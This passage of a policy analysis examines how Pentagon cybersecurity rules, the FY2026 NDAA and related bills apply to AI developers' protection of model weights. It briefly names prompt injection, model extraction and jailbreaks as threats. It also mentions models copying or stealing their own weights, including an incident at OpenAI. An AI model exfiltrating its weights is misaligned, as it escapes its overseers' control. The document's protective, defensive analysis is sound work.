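The best figures come from a May 2026 survey of 302 defense contractors by CyberSheath and Merrill Research, described by Stern (2026) in *The Stern Report*. The average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier but far below the passing score of 88. Confidence that the scores were accurate had fallen from 94 percent in 2024 to 65 percent. Only 1 percent of contractors called themselves completely ready for certification.

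These numbers show that many contractors don't meet the standard, which is a slightly different problem from dishonest reporting, since a company that gives itself a 51 is admitting this. The drop in confidence is more worrying because the system relies on self-assessment, although it could also mean that companies preparing for an outside assessor had started checking their own compliance more carefully. Most of those making this case have something to gain from certification. Arrington built the program, the Cyber AB runs part of it, and CyberSheath sells compliance services.

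Government auditors reviewed 11 outside assessment firms and found that the Pentagon and the Cyber AB had authorized them without verifying every requirement, according to Wiley's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*. Two firms had not signed the required background agreements and codes of conduct. These gaps in paperwork don't show that the firms' assessments were wrong.

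The evidence that self-assessment is unreliable seems stronger than the evidence that certification was worth its price for every small supplier. The Pentagon suspended outside checks for everyone while it reviewed the program, though it could have kept them only for large companies or especially sensitive work.

### The review

The Pentagon set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the task force included leaders from the department's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, as well as the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies declined to name the members.

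The department also asked companies to comment by August 14. Its seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) lists, covered the most prohibitive costs, the controls that reduce risk the most, and ways to streamline self-assessment. The department also asked for ideas for "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", which suggests the Pentagon was already leaning toward relying on companies' own statements.

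It received over 1,100 responses, totaling more than 10,000 pages. On September 9, two days before the 60 days ran out, Davies said that people rather than AI were still reading them, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). More than half of the respondents supported the pause and some kind of reform. The assessment firms asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors followed the rules, and Davies acknowledged that the Pentagon still had to work that out.

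Davies wants to replace CMMC's point-in-time checks with more continuous ones. Her criticism of those checks fits AI developers better than the criticism about cost, since a fast-growing company could have rebuilt its network since an assessment three years earlier. She also complained that CMMC covered only data and did nothing to protect manufacturers' production lines.

Respondents also complained that CUI is labeled inconsistently, which Arrington considers the program's main weakness. She wrote that two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can receive completely different assessments, and suggested that AI could sort the information first and an official could make the final decision. The problem would be worse for AI developers, because nobody has settled whether a model tuned on controlled documents is itself controlled.

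By October 27 the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but these do not yet amount to a replacement program. CMMC's levels and assessment rules are in federal regulations, and the Cyber AB expected changing them to require another round of rulemaking. The delay also affects the AI security framework that Congress ordered in December 2025, which is meant to build on CMMC.

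### CMMC in prototype agreements

The rules that created CMMC cover contracts. The program regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, applies to "DoD contract and subcontract awardees" that handle the relevant information. *Subpart 204.75* of the DFARS requires Pentagon contracting officers to put the CMMC clause in solicitations, contracts and orders. Neither text mentions prototype agreements, and the DFARS does not govern them.

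Pentagon officials nevertheless intended to apply CMMC to other transaction agreements. In 2020 Arrington said that it would apply to them and that officials could write it into the technical specifications, according to Nextgov's *Cyber and other transaction agreements* (2020). The January 2025 memo also directed program offices to choose a CMMC level for grants and other legal agreements outside the FAR. Inside Government Contracts' *How Will DoW Determine Which Level of CMMC Applies to My Agreement* (2025) concluded that the memo was meant to cover all the department's agreements, but that it was unclear whether the current leadership would insist on this.

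The July 2026 instructions support the same reading. They direct "agreements officers", who sign prototype agreements, to remove outside assessments from existing agreements, which would make little sense if those agreements could never include CMMC.

So CMMC could apply to a prototype agreement only if the Pentagon wrote it in. The four AI awards date from June and July 2025, after the memo but before Phase 1, and the published accounts mention no CMMC level. The Pentagon could have added one in a later amendment. If it added a requirement for outside certification, its officials have been under orders since July 2026 to remove it. The most they can now require under CMMC is a Level 2 self-assessment.

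CMMC covers only unclassified systems, so it would not apply to OpenAI's work on classified networks. If a successful prototype led to an ordinary procurement contract, that contract could include the CMMC clause under the standard rules, unless the Pentagon was buying only off-the-shelf products.

### The price of a false score

With outside assessments suspended, the main deterrent to an inflated score is the *False Claims Act*. Under this federal law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement material to such a claim, can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. The law covers requests for money "under a contract or otherwise", so it also applies to companies with prototype agreements.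 Pillsbury's lawyers warned contractors that the July suspension did not remove the risk of liability.

In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. According to Ancitus, a firm that sells compliance services, the company had reported a score of 104 when its actual score was −142. Ancitus counts nine cybersecurity settlements that year, worth $52 million in total, and says that whistleblowers started five of the cases.

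Damages under the False Claims Act would be small for a frontier developer. Even if a court treated the whole first payment on one of the AI awards as a loss, triple damages would come to about $6 million. A finding of fraud could cost a company much more in future government business, and an engineer who knows that a score is wrong has a financial reason to report it. The Cyber AB argues that the law has not made self-assessment work. The MORSECORP case gives that argument some support, since the company was already subject to the law when it reported its score.

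Liability also depends on what a company has said about its security. Suppose a developer reports 110 points for its enclave and tells the Pentagon that no other system holds controlled information, although its managers know that engineers have copied the maintenance questions to the training cluster. The company may be liable if that statement affects payment. But if the questions never left the enclave and the score is correct, the company would have made no false statement about security even if a thief took every model on the training cluster, because nobody has asked it to say how it protects its base models.

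### What the four developers hold

The public cannot look up whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has a CMMC status, because the Pentagon does not publish a list of companies that have completed self-assessments or received certificates. Its procurement officials can see the results, and a company can see its own and choose to share them. Any of the four could be among the roughly 2,000 certified contractors, or could have assessed itself to bid on other work, without a public record of it.

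More public evidence exists about cloud services because providers advertise their authorizations to attract customers. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first model, it said the tools on the platform were certified for CUI and Impact Level 5. Anthropic's award announcement described its business product only as "accredited".

Such an authorization covers a particular service, and the company that runs the servers may hold it. If Amazon or Microsoft hosts a developer's model in a government cloud, the host's authorization can satisfy the Pentagon's requirements for that service even if the developer has none of its own. Assessors then look at the servers where Pentagon staff use the model and have no reason to visit the developer's training cluster, where the original weights are.

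## December 2025 onward: Congress orders security rules that name model weights

On December 18, 2025, about five weeks after CMMC entered contracts, President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. Section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI the Pentagon acquires and to require the companies that build, run or store that AI to follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in the AI law database AGORA, reproduces the text, which mentions model weights by name.

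Under the older rules, a company's duties depend on where it keeps the government's information. Section 1513 covers the AI system itself and the things used to make it, so it could apply to a developer's own weights. Whether it does depends on the meaning of "acquired" and on a framework the Pentagon has not published.

### What the definition includes

The law defines covered AI as an AI or machine learning system "acquired by" the Pentagon, together with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. It gives these examples:

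- source code;
- the numerical parameters of the trained system, including model weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it;
- the data used to develop it;
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness.

Naming the weights avoids most of the arguments over clause 252.204-7012, because nobody has to show that some other law requires controls on them or decide whether they are software or data. The list also includes training methods, although they are much harder to protect than a file.

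The requirements will apply to any "covered entity", meaning one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon, a phrase that includes prototype agreements. However, the law requires the Secretary to impose the requirements by amending the DFARS or taking "other similar action", and an amended DFARS would not automatically apply to the four AI awards. To cover those, the Pentagon would need another measure, such as a regulation like the one that extended incident reporting to every form of agreement in 2015.

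All of this is an instruction to the Secretary. Until the Pentagon acts on it, Section 1513 gives a developer no new duties.

### When the Pentagon only rents a model

Suppose a Pentagon office buys 5,000 accounts on a model that runs on the developer's servers. The office's staff can query the model, but the Pentagon never receives the weights. The developer keeps a master copy of them in its research storage and is already training its next model on the cluster that trained this one. Has the Pentagon acquired an AI system?

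In ordinary English, paying to use a model probably does not count as acquiring it, just as renting a car does not count as acquiring the car. Congress also distinguished between using and acquiring elsewhere in the same law. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from both using and acquiring certain foreign AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and Section 1512 deals with models "used in national defense applications". Congress could have mentioned use in Section 1513 too. The framework must also address the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense", a phrase that does not naturally describe a company's chatbot. On this narrow reading, the law covers neither the master copy nor the cluster.

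Procurement law supports a broader reading. Its general definition of "acquisition", in title 41 of the U.S. Code, includes buying or leasing services as well as property, so a Pentagon buyer would call a chatbot subscription an acquisition. Section 1513 also applies to companies that "host" covered AI, as a developer does when it sells access. That isn't decisive, since a company can also host a system that the Pentagon owns. But a test based on ownership would exclude some of the AI that the military relies on most. Tech Policy Press points out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which analyzes satellite images and drone footage, and licenses it to the Army.

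If the Pentagon has acquired the hosted model, the law fairly clearly covers the master copy. The definition refers to the system's numerical parameters, not a particular file, and those numbers are the same in every copy. The definition also includes training data and methods, which buyers almost never receive, so listing them would make little sense if the law protected only what the developer hands over.

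The rules may not cover the training cluster itself, since everything on the list is information and a cluster is not obviously a "component" of a model it once trained. But if the cluster still stores the model's source code, training data or old checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the developer would have to protect them there. The rules would not cover a new model on the same cluster, because the Pentagon hasn't acquired it yet. So even the broad reading leaves out unreleased models, which may be the worst ones to lose. These models may still get some indirect protection, because developers reuse much of their code and many of their methods from one model to the next.

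| What the Pentagon buys | Narrow reading of "acquired" | Broad reading of "acquired" |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model for its own servers | Covers the developer's master copy as an associated component | The same |
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Covers nothing | Covers the model, the master copy, and the code, data and methods behind it |
| Access through another company | Covers nothing | Covers the model, but binds only companies that have a relevant agreement with the Pentagon |
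| Nothing yet, because the developer hasn't released the model | Covers nothing | Covers only what the model shares with one that the Pentagon has acquired |

If Palantir or a cloud provider signs the agreement and the developer only supplies the model, the security requirements apply to the signing company but may not apply to the developer, which holds the master copy of the weights. The Pentagon could make the signing company pass the requirements down to the developer, as clause 252.204-7012 does, but Section 1513 doesn't require this.

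The broad reading seems stronger, mainly because of the procurement definition and the items that buyers never receive. But the Pentagon will decide first, and it could choose the narrow reading to save money and time. A developer exempted by that choice would have no reason to complain.

### The risks and the strictest tier

The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security. The law lists supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data, as well as deliberate tampering and the exposure or theft of AI systems or data. It also lists continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It mentions insider threats only from the Pentagon's own workforce. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon can add contractors' employees, and it has good reason to, because a developer's engineers usually have far more access to the weights than Pentagon staff do.

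Security must be "proportional" to the risk that theft of the technology, or tampering with it, would pose to national security or foreign policy. This is a large change from NIST SP 800-171, which sets the same 110 requirements whether a system holds routine maintenance manuals or a government version of a frontier model.

The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable AI systems that may interest hackers most. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection "similar to" that of *national security systems*. Federal law uses this term for systems that agencies or their contractors use for purposes such as intelligence, command of military forces, weapons and classified information.

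That standard is loose because national security systems range from nuclear command networks to unclassified systems that directly support a military mission, and the government doesn't protect them all equally. The Pentagon could meet it with fairly moderate controls or with security close to that of a top secret network. Section 1513 also directs the Pentagon to design the extra requirements for all Pentagon software where feasible, with special provisions for highly capable AI. Many of the measures that best protect weights would have to go in those provisions, because ordinary software doesn't need them.

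### What it takes to keep weights from a state

RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights is still the usual reference for how much security is enough. It describes five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable governments, and defines a security level for each. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of that kind.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's rough picture of the operation |
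|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

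The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 prevent a lot of ordinary crime. But a company could meet all of them and still be unable to stop a hundred people who spend a year attacking it, some of whom might bribe an employee or get hired themselves.

The Pentagon took the 24 extra requirements of CMMC Level 3 from SP 800-172, NIST's supplement on defending against advanced hackers. They include a security operations center that runs around the clock and a team that searches for intruders already inside, which would both help a great deal. But the Pentagon left out the supplement's requirement that two people approve sensitive operations, which would be one of the most useful controls on copying weights.

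Weights are also harder to protect than documents because of how companies use them. A restricted manual can stay encrypted on a server, where a few people open it each month, but a company earns money from a commercial model only while the weights are in the memory of many servers that answer questions from the public. Researchers also constantly want copies to test and fine-tune. RAND therefore recommended keeping fewer copies in fewer places, letting fewer people read them, hardening the software through which everyone else uses the model, and encrypting the weights even while chips compute with them.

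At the highest levels, RAND's measures include physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because text is tiny compared with a weight file. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief who controls the server needs about 19 months to extract a two-terabyte file. A thief who controls 100 such servers and takes a different piece from each needs about six days, so a developer also needs a limit on the total and a way to detect traffic that isn't text. SP 800-171 requires companies to control outgoing connections but does not cap the amount of data.

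Some developers have voluntarily gone beyond the federal standard. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of stricter protections for its strongest models, though it did not claim that these protections would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. That is consistent with the security reviews the Financial Times described in December 2026, which put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's level three. If the Pentagon set its strictest tier at level four or five, probably neither company could meet it soon. In 2024 RAND thought that level five was not yet achievable and that developers would need the national security community's help to reach it.

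Parts of RAND's scale are out of date. Its staffing figures come from a time when AI gave hackers little help, and ten people with a 2026 model can probably do more than ten people could in 2024. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI also showed that the attacker may be a model already running inside the company. A cap on outgoing data cannot protect a training method short enough to explain in a phone call. Section 1513 covers such methods, but to protect them a developer would have to restrict what its researchers tell each other, which would slow them down much more than a bandwidth limit would.

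Section 6601 of the same act also requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI technology against theft and sabotage by nation-states. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* says that the agency will share it with companies in unclassified and classified forms. The guidance is not limited to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so it could cover unreleased models and research clusters. But it is advisory, so a developer could ignore it unless the Pentagon wrote it into an agreement.

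### Building on a suspended program

Under Section 1513, the framework should extend existing Pentagon security programs, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible." Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

The Pentagon can still set requirements during the suspension. Congress ordered the Secretary to impose the framework's best practices on companies, without making this depend on certification. The phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" also allows the Pentagon to build on something else. It could immediately require two-person approval for copying weights, at least in new agreements, without waiting for assessors.

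The weak point is how compliance would be checked. If the framework followed CMMC as it stands, a developer would assess its own protection of its model weights and a company official would sign the result. Government assessors could instead check the handful of companies that train frontier models. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to evaluate commercial products for continuous monitoring, which fits the direction Davies wants for CMMC.

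A second problem would exist even if CMMC were running normally. If the Pentagon only added requirements for the systems that CMMC already covers, a developer could keep its master copy of the weights outside the assessed enclave, where the new requirements wouldn't apply. To protect the weights, the Pentagon would have to make the presence of covered AI a reason to assess a system.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing any of this. Crowell & Moring warned in January 2026 that CMMC also began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and took years to finalize. Almost six years passed between that act and the first CMMC contracts. At the same pace, AI security requirements would enter contracts in late 2031. The Pentagon can move faster, as it did with its class deviation of May 2024.

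### Security against speed

Congress requires the Secretary to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of reducing security risks. Requirements must also be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to what each company does with the AI. A firm that only stores a model, for example, should not have to meet rules written for a firm that trains it.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favor speed. They cite a January 9, 2026 AI strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump ordered Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to update their purchasing within 120 days so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. The commentators conclude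 that Congress may have to be persistent to get a serious cost-benefit analysis.

Lawfare is somewhat more hopeful, describing cybersecurity as one safety issue on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree. Hegseth included "AI capabilities employed securely" in his definition of responsible AI. But employing a model securely mostly means protecting the Pentagon's networks and data while people use it, which the Pentagon can do without anyone looking at the developer's research storage.

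The rules could burden developers considerably. Encrypting a backup takes little effort, but a rule that stops hundreds of researchers from copying weights to their own test machines would affect their work every day. Crowell & Moring's lawyers expected Section 1513 to influence security well beyond defense because the Pentagon buys so much. That may be right for ordinary software suppliers, but it is less convincing for a company that received a first payment of $2 million and earns billions elsewhere, because it could refuse the strictest tier and sell to the Pentagon through someone else. The Pentagon would then have to choose between weakening the requirement and losing direct access to the model.

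But a theft could help a foreign government defeat the military's own copy of the model, a harm that contract prices don't reflect. The law requires the Pentagon to count benefits to "national security and technological leadership" as well as to itself, so the Pentagon would be entitled to ask for more security than its purchases alone could justify.

### Section 1512 and the missed or unseen deadlines

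Section 1512 deals with the Pentagon's own practices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, which meant by June 16, 2026. The policy must address several attacks that are specific to AI:

- *Model serialization attacks*, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file.
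- *Prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads, such as a web page, contains instructions that hijack it.
- *Model extraction*, in which an attacker reconstructs a model or its abilities, typically by sending it many questions. Distillation of a rival's model is closely related.
- Jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It would bind Pentagon offices, and could reach a developer only if those offices put its standards into their agreements. Theft of the weight file from the developer is not on the list of threats, although "data leakage" might be broad enough to include it. (The Congressional Research Service's summary says that the policy must extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, but in the statute that instruction belongs to Section 1513.)

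Section 1512 also required the Secretary to review how well the Pentagon secures its AI and to report to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, including foreign models, and recommend improvements. It must also consider commercial tools that protect AI systems while they run and say whether the Pentagon needs more money or legal authority.

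Section 1513 had one firm date: a status update to the congressional defense committees, also due on June 16.

As of early December 2026, the policy, the status update, the August report and the Section 1513 framework do not appear to be public. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date had passed and argued that the framework's content mattered more than the report about it. In August, another Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the Section 1512 report as due in three weeks. The Pentagon may well have delivered the status update and the August report to the committees without publishing them, since neither section requires publication. That is less likely to explain the missing framework, because companies would need to see it to follow it. Its requirements are therefore almost certainly not yet in force.

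A more visible result may come from Section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to complete a standard way of assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues note that the mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year and exclude those used solely for research and testing. A very powerful model that a small cyber unit was trying out could therefore be exempt.

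### Would weight theft be an AI incident?

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Under Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a Pentagon official would collect reports, look for recurring problems and coordinate the response. The Pentagon would need a written plan for fixing the most serious problems, and would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before it continued to use the system.

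The bill defines a covered AI incident as an event "in which an artificial intelligence system" itself causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, or seriously reduces the performance of a mission. Near misses also count.

An ordinary weight theft would very probably not be a covered incident, because the AI system's behavior doesn't change when a human hacker copies its weight file. It would be different if a model copied its own weights to an outside server, because the model would be operating outside its approved limits.

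The bill's definition of a vulnerability comes closer. It includes an exploitable weakness in an AI system "or related component" that could affect a mission or compromise the system's integrity. A badly protected storage server might qualify, because an adversary with the weights could arguably work out how to make the military's copy fail. But security engineers use "integrity" to mean that nobody has altered something. Their word for keeping it secret is "confidentiality," which the definition doesn't mention. A developer could report the weak server under this program and then have no duty to report that someone had used it to steal the model.

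It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report anything, a question the law firm Wiley raised in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The bill would make the Secretary "require prompt reporting" without saying from whom or how quickly. Contractors could make good-faith reports through a protected channel, but the protection is limited. The Pentagon could not punish a company based on the report alone, though it could still act on other evidence. Wiley also worried that the bill's broad definitions could make companies hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models.

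Other bills from the same summer show that naming weight theft is not difficult. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) released a draft that lists "model theft or extraction attacks" among the techniques that can exploit an AI security vulnerability. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) goes much further. It would require a clause in the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers, and the first type of incident it lists is the theft of, or unauthorized access to, model weights. The definition also includes a model's attempts to steal its own weights, and credible evidence that someone has tried.

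Gillibrand's bill would give a developer 72 hours from discovery to report a theft, and seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behavior that it had not already disclosed, such as a large increase in a model's hacking ability. The Pentagon would pass each report to offices including the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and Cyber Command, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. The clause would have to be added to existing agreements within 90 days of enactment. The bill counts any "other agreement" as a contract, so the clause would apply to the four AI awards if the Secretary designated the companies' models as frontier models.

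The clause would apply to any model that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", even if the Pentagon never acquired it. If an unreleased model were stolen from a research cluster that held no Pentagon data, the developer would have three days to report it, whereas clause 252.204-7012 requires no report. The incident-reporting section would not require the developer to secure the cluster, though the developer might do so to avoid having to explain a theft to Congress.

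The House program has made more progress than Gillibrand's bill. It was in the defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June, according to MeriTalk, and in the version the House passed on July 22. The vote was mostly along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the count as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk reports 219 to 206. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version eight days earlier, largely because of the war in Iran. Basumallik and colleagues list AI incident reporting among the subjects of the House and Senate drafts, but that doesn't mean the Senate adopted Gillibrand's definition.

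In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, still cited the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. Congress was working on the authorization bill in early December, so the incident program was not yet law and negotiators could still add weight theft to the program's definition.

The House bill's own Section 1512 also sets a goal of getting new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, while meeting the security standards that the 2026 act requires. Thirty days might be enough to test a model for jailbreaks, but it is very little time to check how a developer protects the master copy, unless the Pentagon inspected the company before the model came out.

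## January to May 2026: models move onto classified networks

The Pentagon had already set the 30-day goal that appears in the House bill. In its January 9 AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) required the newest frontier models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, as GovCIO Media reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department also told offices to accept one another's security authorizations faster, so that a system one office has approved does not have to wait for a second review at the next.

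The memo's best-known instruction covers how the military may use a model. According to Defense One (2026), officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused such terms, which led to its break with the Pentagon, and its competitors' models replaced its own on classified networks.

A company could carry out one of the 2025 prototype projects without cleared employees if the work involved only unclassified questions. Once its staff need classified information, a separate body of rules imposes additional duties, even under a prototype agreement.

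### From one model to eight agreements

In January, Hegseth announced at SpaceX that xAI's Grok would go onto both classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. But *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports, partly from unnamed sources, that Claude Gov was still the only large language model working on classified networks in early March. The military could use Claude Gov under Anthropic's own agreement or separately through Palantir. OpenAI and xAI had signed for classified work, but their models weren't ready.

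OpenAI negotiated its deal in about three days and signed it on February 27. It did not identify the type of agreement at the time, but documents that The Intercept obtained show an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI is to embed engineers with the military to help staff set up and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The "System Oversight" section is redacted, so it could describe how OpenAI monitors the system, how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI, or something else.

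OpenAI has described part of the arrangement. The company says that the model runs only in the cloud, that cleared personnel are involved, and that OpenAI controls access and monitoring through its "safety stack", a set of filters and other checks around the model (reported in Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Level 7, the latter presumably meaning networks above Secret. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the companies will also provide resources to get their products running at both levels.

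The list mixes model developers with companies that mainly run data centers. Oracle (2026), for example, described its agreement as one to deploy AI on classified cloud networks. The announcement does not specify which company will run which model on whose servers, although the security duties depend heavily on that. On July 2, Senator Warren's office criticized the department in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) for telling Congress and the public too little about how it uses these tools.

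By September, OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use on Palantir's Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On the unclassified side, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, at Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

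### Getting a clearance

The main rule for companies that handle classified information is the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It defines a "classified contract" as any contract, license, agreement or grant that a company can't perform without access to classified information. A prototype agreement that requires such access clearly fits. Unlike the requirements in NIST SP 800-171, the manual's duties apply even if the parties don't write them into the agreement.

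The company first needs a *facility clearance*, an official finding that it may have access to classified information up to a certain level. The clearance belongs to a legal entity, not a building. A company can't apply on its own; a government office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must also be organized and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and have a cleared senior manager, security officer and insider threat official. The government can grant an interim clearance while it finishes its investigation.

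A company with a clearance can't keep classified files until the government separately approves its storage, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*. A developer whose engineers read classified material only at a military base could have a clearance without approved storage.

The government also reviews *foreign ownership, control or influence*, which is whether a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or harm classified work. For example, if a foreign state's investment fund buys 4 percent of a developer but has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that keeps the fund away from classified information may be enough. If the fund does have that right, the company may need a formal security agreement and at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director. An owner that effectively controls the company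 faces stricter measures, such as handing its votes to government-approved US citizens. Because the review focuses on classified information, it might not stop the fund from learning about the developer's commercial training methods.

To see classified information, employees must have a clearance and a specific need for that information. Non-citizens can get only limited access, in rare cases, and never to Top Secret or intelligence information. This is awkward for AI developers, which recruit researchers worldwide, because the person who best understands a model's failure may not be allowed to see the classified prompt that caused it.

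A cleared company must also run an *insider threat program*, which collects and reports signs that someone with authorized access may do harm. Cleared employees get training every year, and the company monitors what users do on classified systems. But the regulation defines an insider as one of the contractor's *cleared* personnel, which excludes a researcher who has no clearance but can copy every unreleased model on the training cluster.

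The government must authorize a company's own computer system before the company uses it for classified work. Officials then review the company's security program repeatedly, sometimes without notice. *Procedures*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the company to inspect itself at least once a year and its senior manager to certify the inspection in writing. The July 2026 suspension of outside CMMC assessments did not affect any of these requirements or reviews.

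### What a cleared company must report

The duties in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* are much broader than the duty to report cyber incidents under clause 252.204-7012. Most reports go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors for the Pentagon. A cleared company must report:

- **Lost or compromised classified information.** The company starts an inquiry immediately and reports promptly if it confirms a loss or a suspected compromise. A final report names the people responsible and explains what the company has changed.
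- **Suspicious contacts.** These include any attempt to draw information out of a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service has made the employee a target.
- **Changes in the company.** Examples are a change of ownership, new senior managers, and material changes in foreign influence. When SpaceX took in xAI, for instance, any cleared company involved would have had to report a change in who controlled it.
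- **Possible espionage or sabotage.** The company must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office about actual, probable or possible cases "at any of its locations", and send DCSA a copy.
- **Cyber incidents on classified systems.** The company must report these immediately, with a description of the intruder's method, any malware it has isolated, and a summary of the Pentagon information at risk.

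Cleared employees have duties of their own, such as reporting foreign travel and foreign contacts, according to the Federal Register (2020).

The duty to report cyber incidents partly implements section 393 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023). The section requires the Pentagon to set up procedures under which cleared defense contractors "rapidly" report each successful penetration of a covered network. A *cleared defense contractor* is a private company that the Pentagon has cleared to access, receive or store classified information while bidding for a contract or supporting a Pentagon program. A *covered network* holds or processes information that was created by or for the Pentagon and that the contractor must give enhanced protection.

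A clearance does not bring all of a company's computers under section 393. A commercial cluster with no Pentagon information on it is not a covered network, even if many of the engineers who use it have clearances. After a report, the Pentagon can demand access only to determine what Pentagon information the intruder took, as under section 391. For unclassified systems, the industrial security rule defers to the company's contract, which normally requires a report within 72 hours if covered defense information is involved.

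A parallel law in the U.S. Code, *Reports to the intelligence community on penetrations of networks and information systems*, covers contractors cleared for intelligence work. It is less likely to apply to OpenAI's February agreement because, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

### Who runs the servers

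In one possible arrangement, the developer holds the clearance and runs its own authorized classified system. It copies the weights onto that system, its cleared staff operate the model, and military users connect to it. If an intruder gets in, the developer has to report the intrusion, and it controls the evidence and can see at once whether the intruder accessed the weights.

If Palantir or a cloud company runs the system and the developer supplies the model, the host needs the clearance and the system authorization, and it reports any intrusion. The developer may need no clearance, because under the regulation a subcontract that does not require access to classified information is not a classified contract. For example, a developer could hand over a weight file and an instruction manual, and its employees would never see a military prompt.

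In that case the developer might not learn that its own model had been stolen, because the host reports to the government and the details may be classified. The developer would need a term in its agreement requiring the host to notify it, and perhaps a cleared employee who could receive the information.

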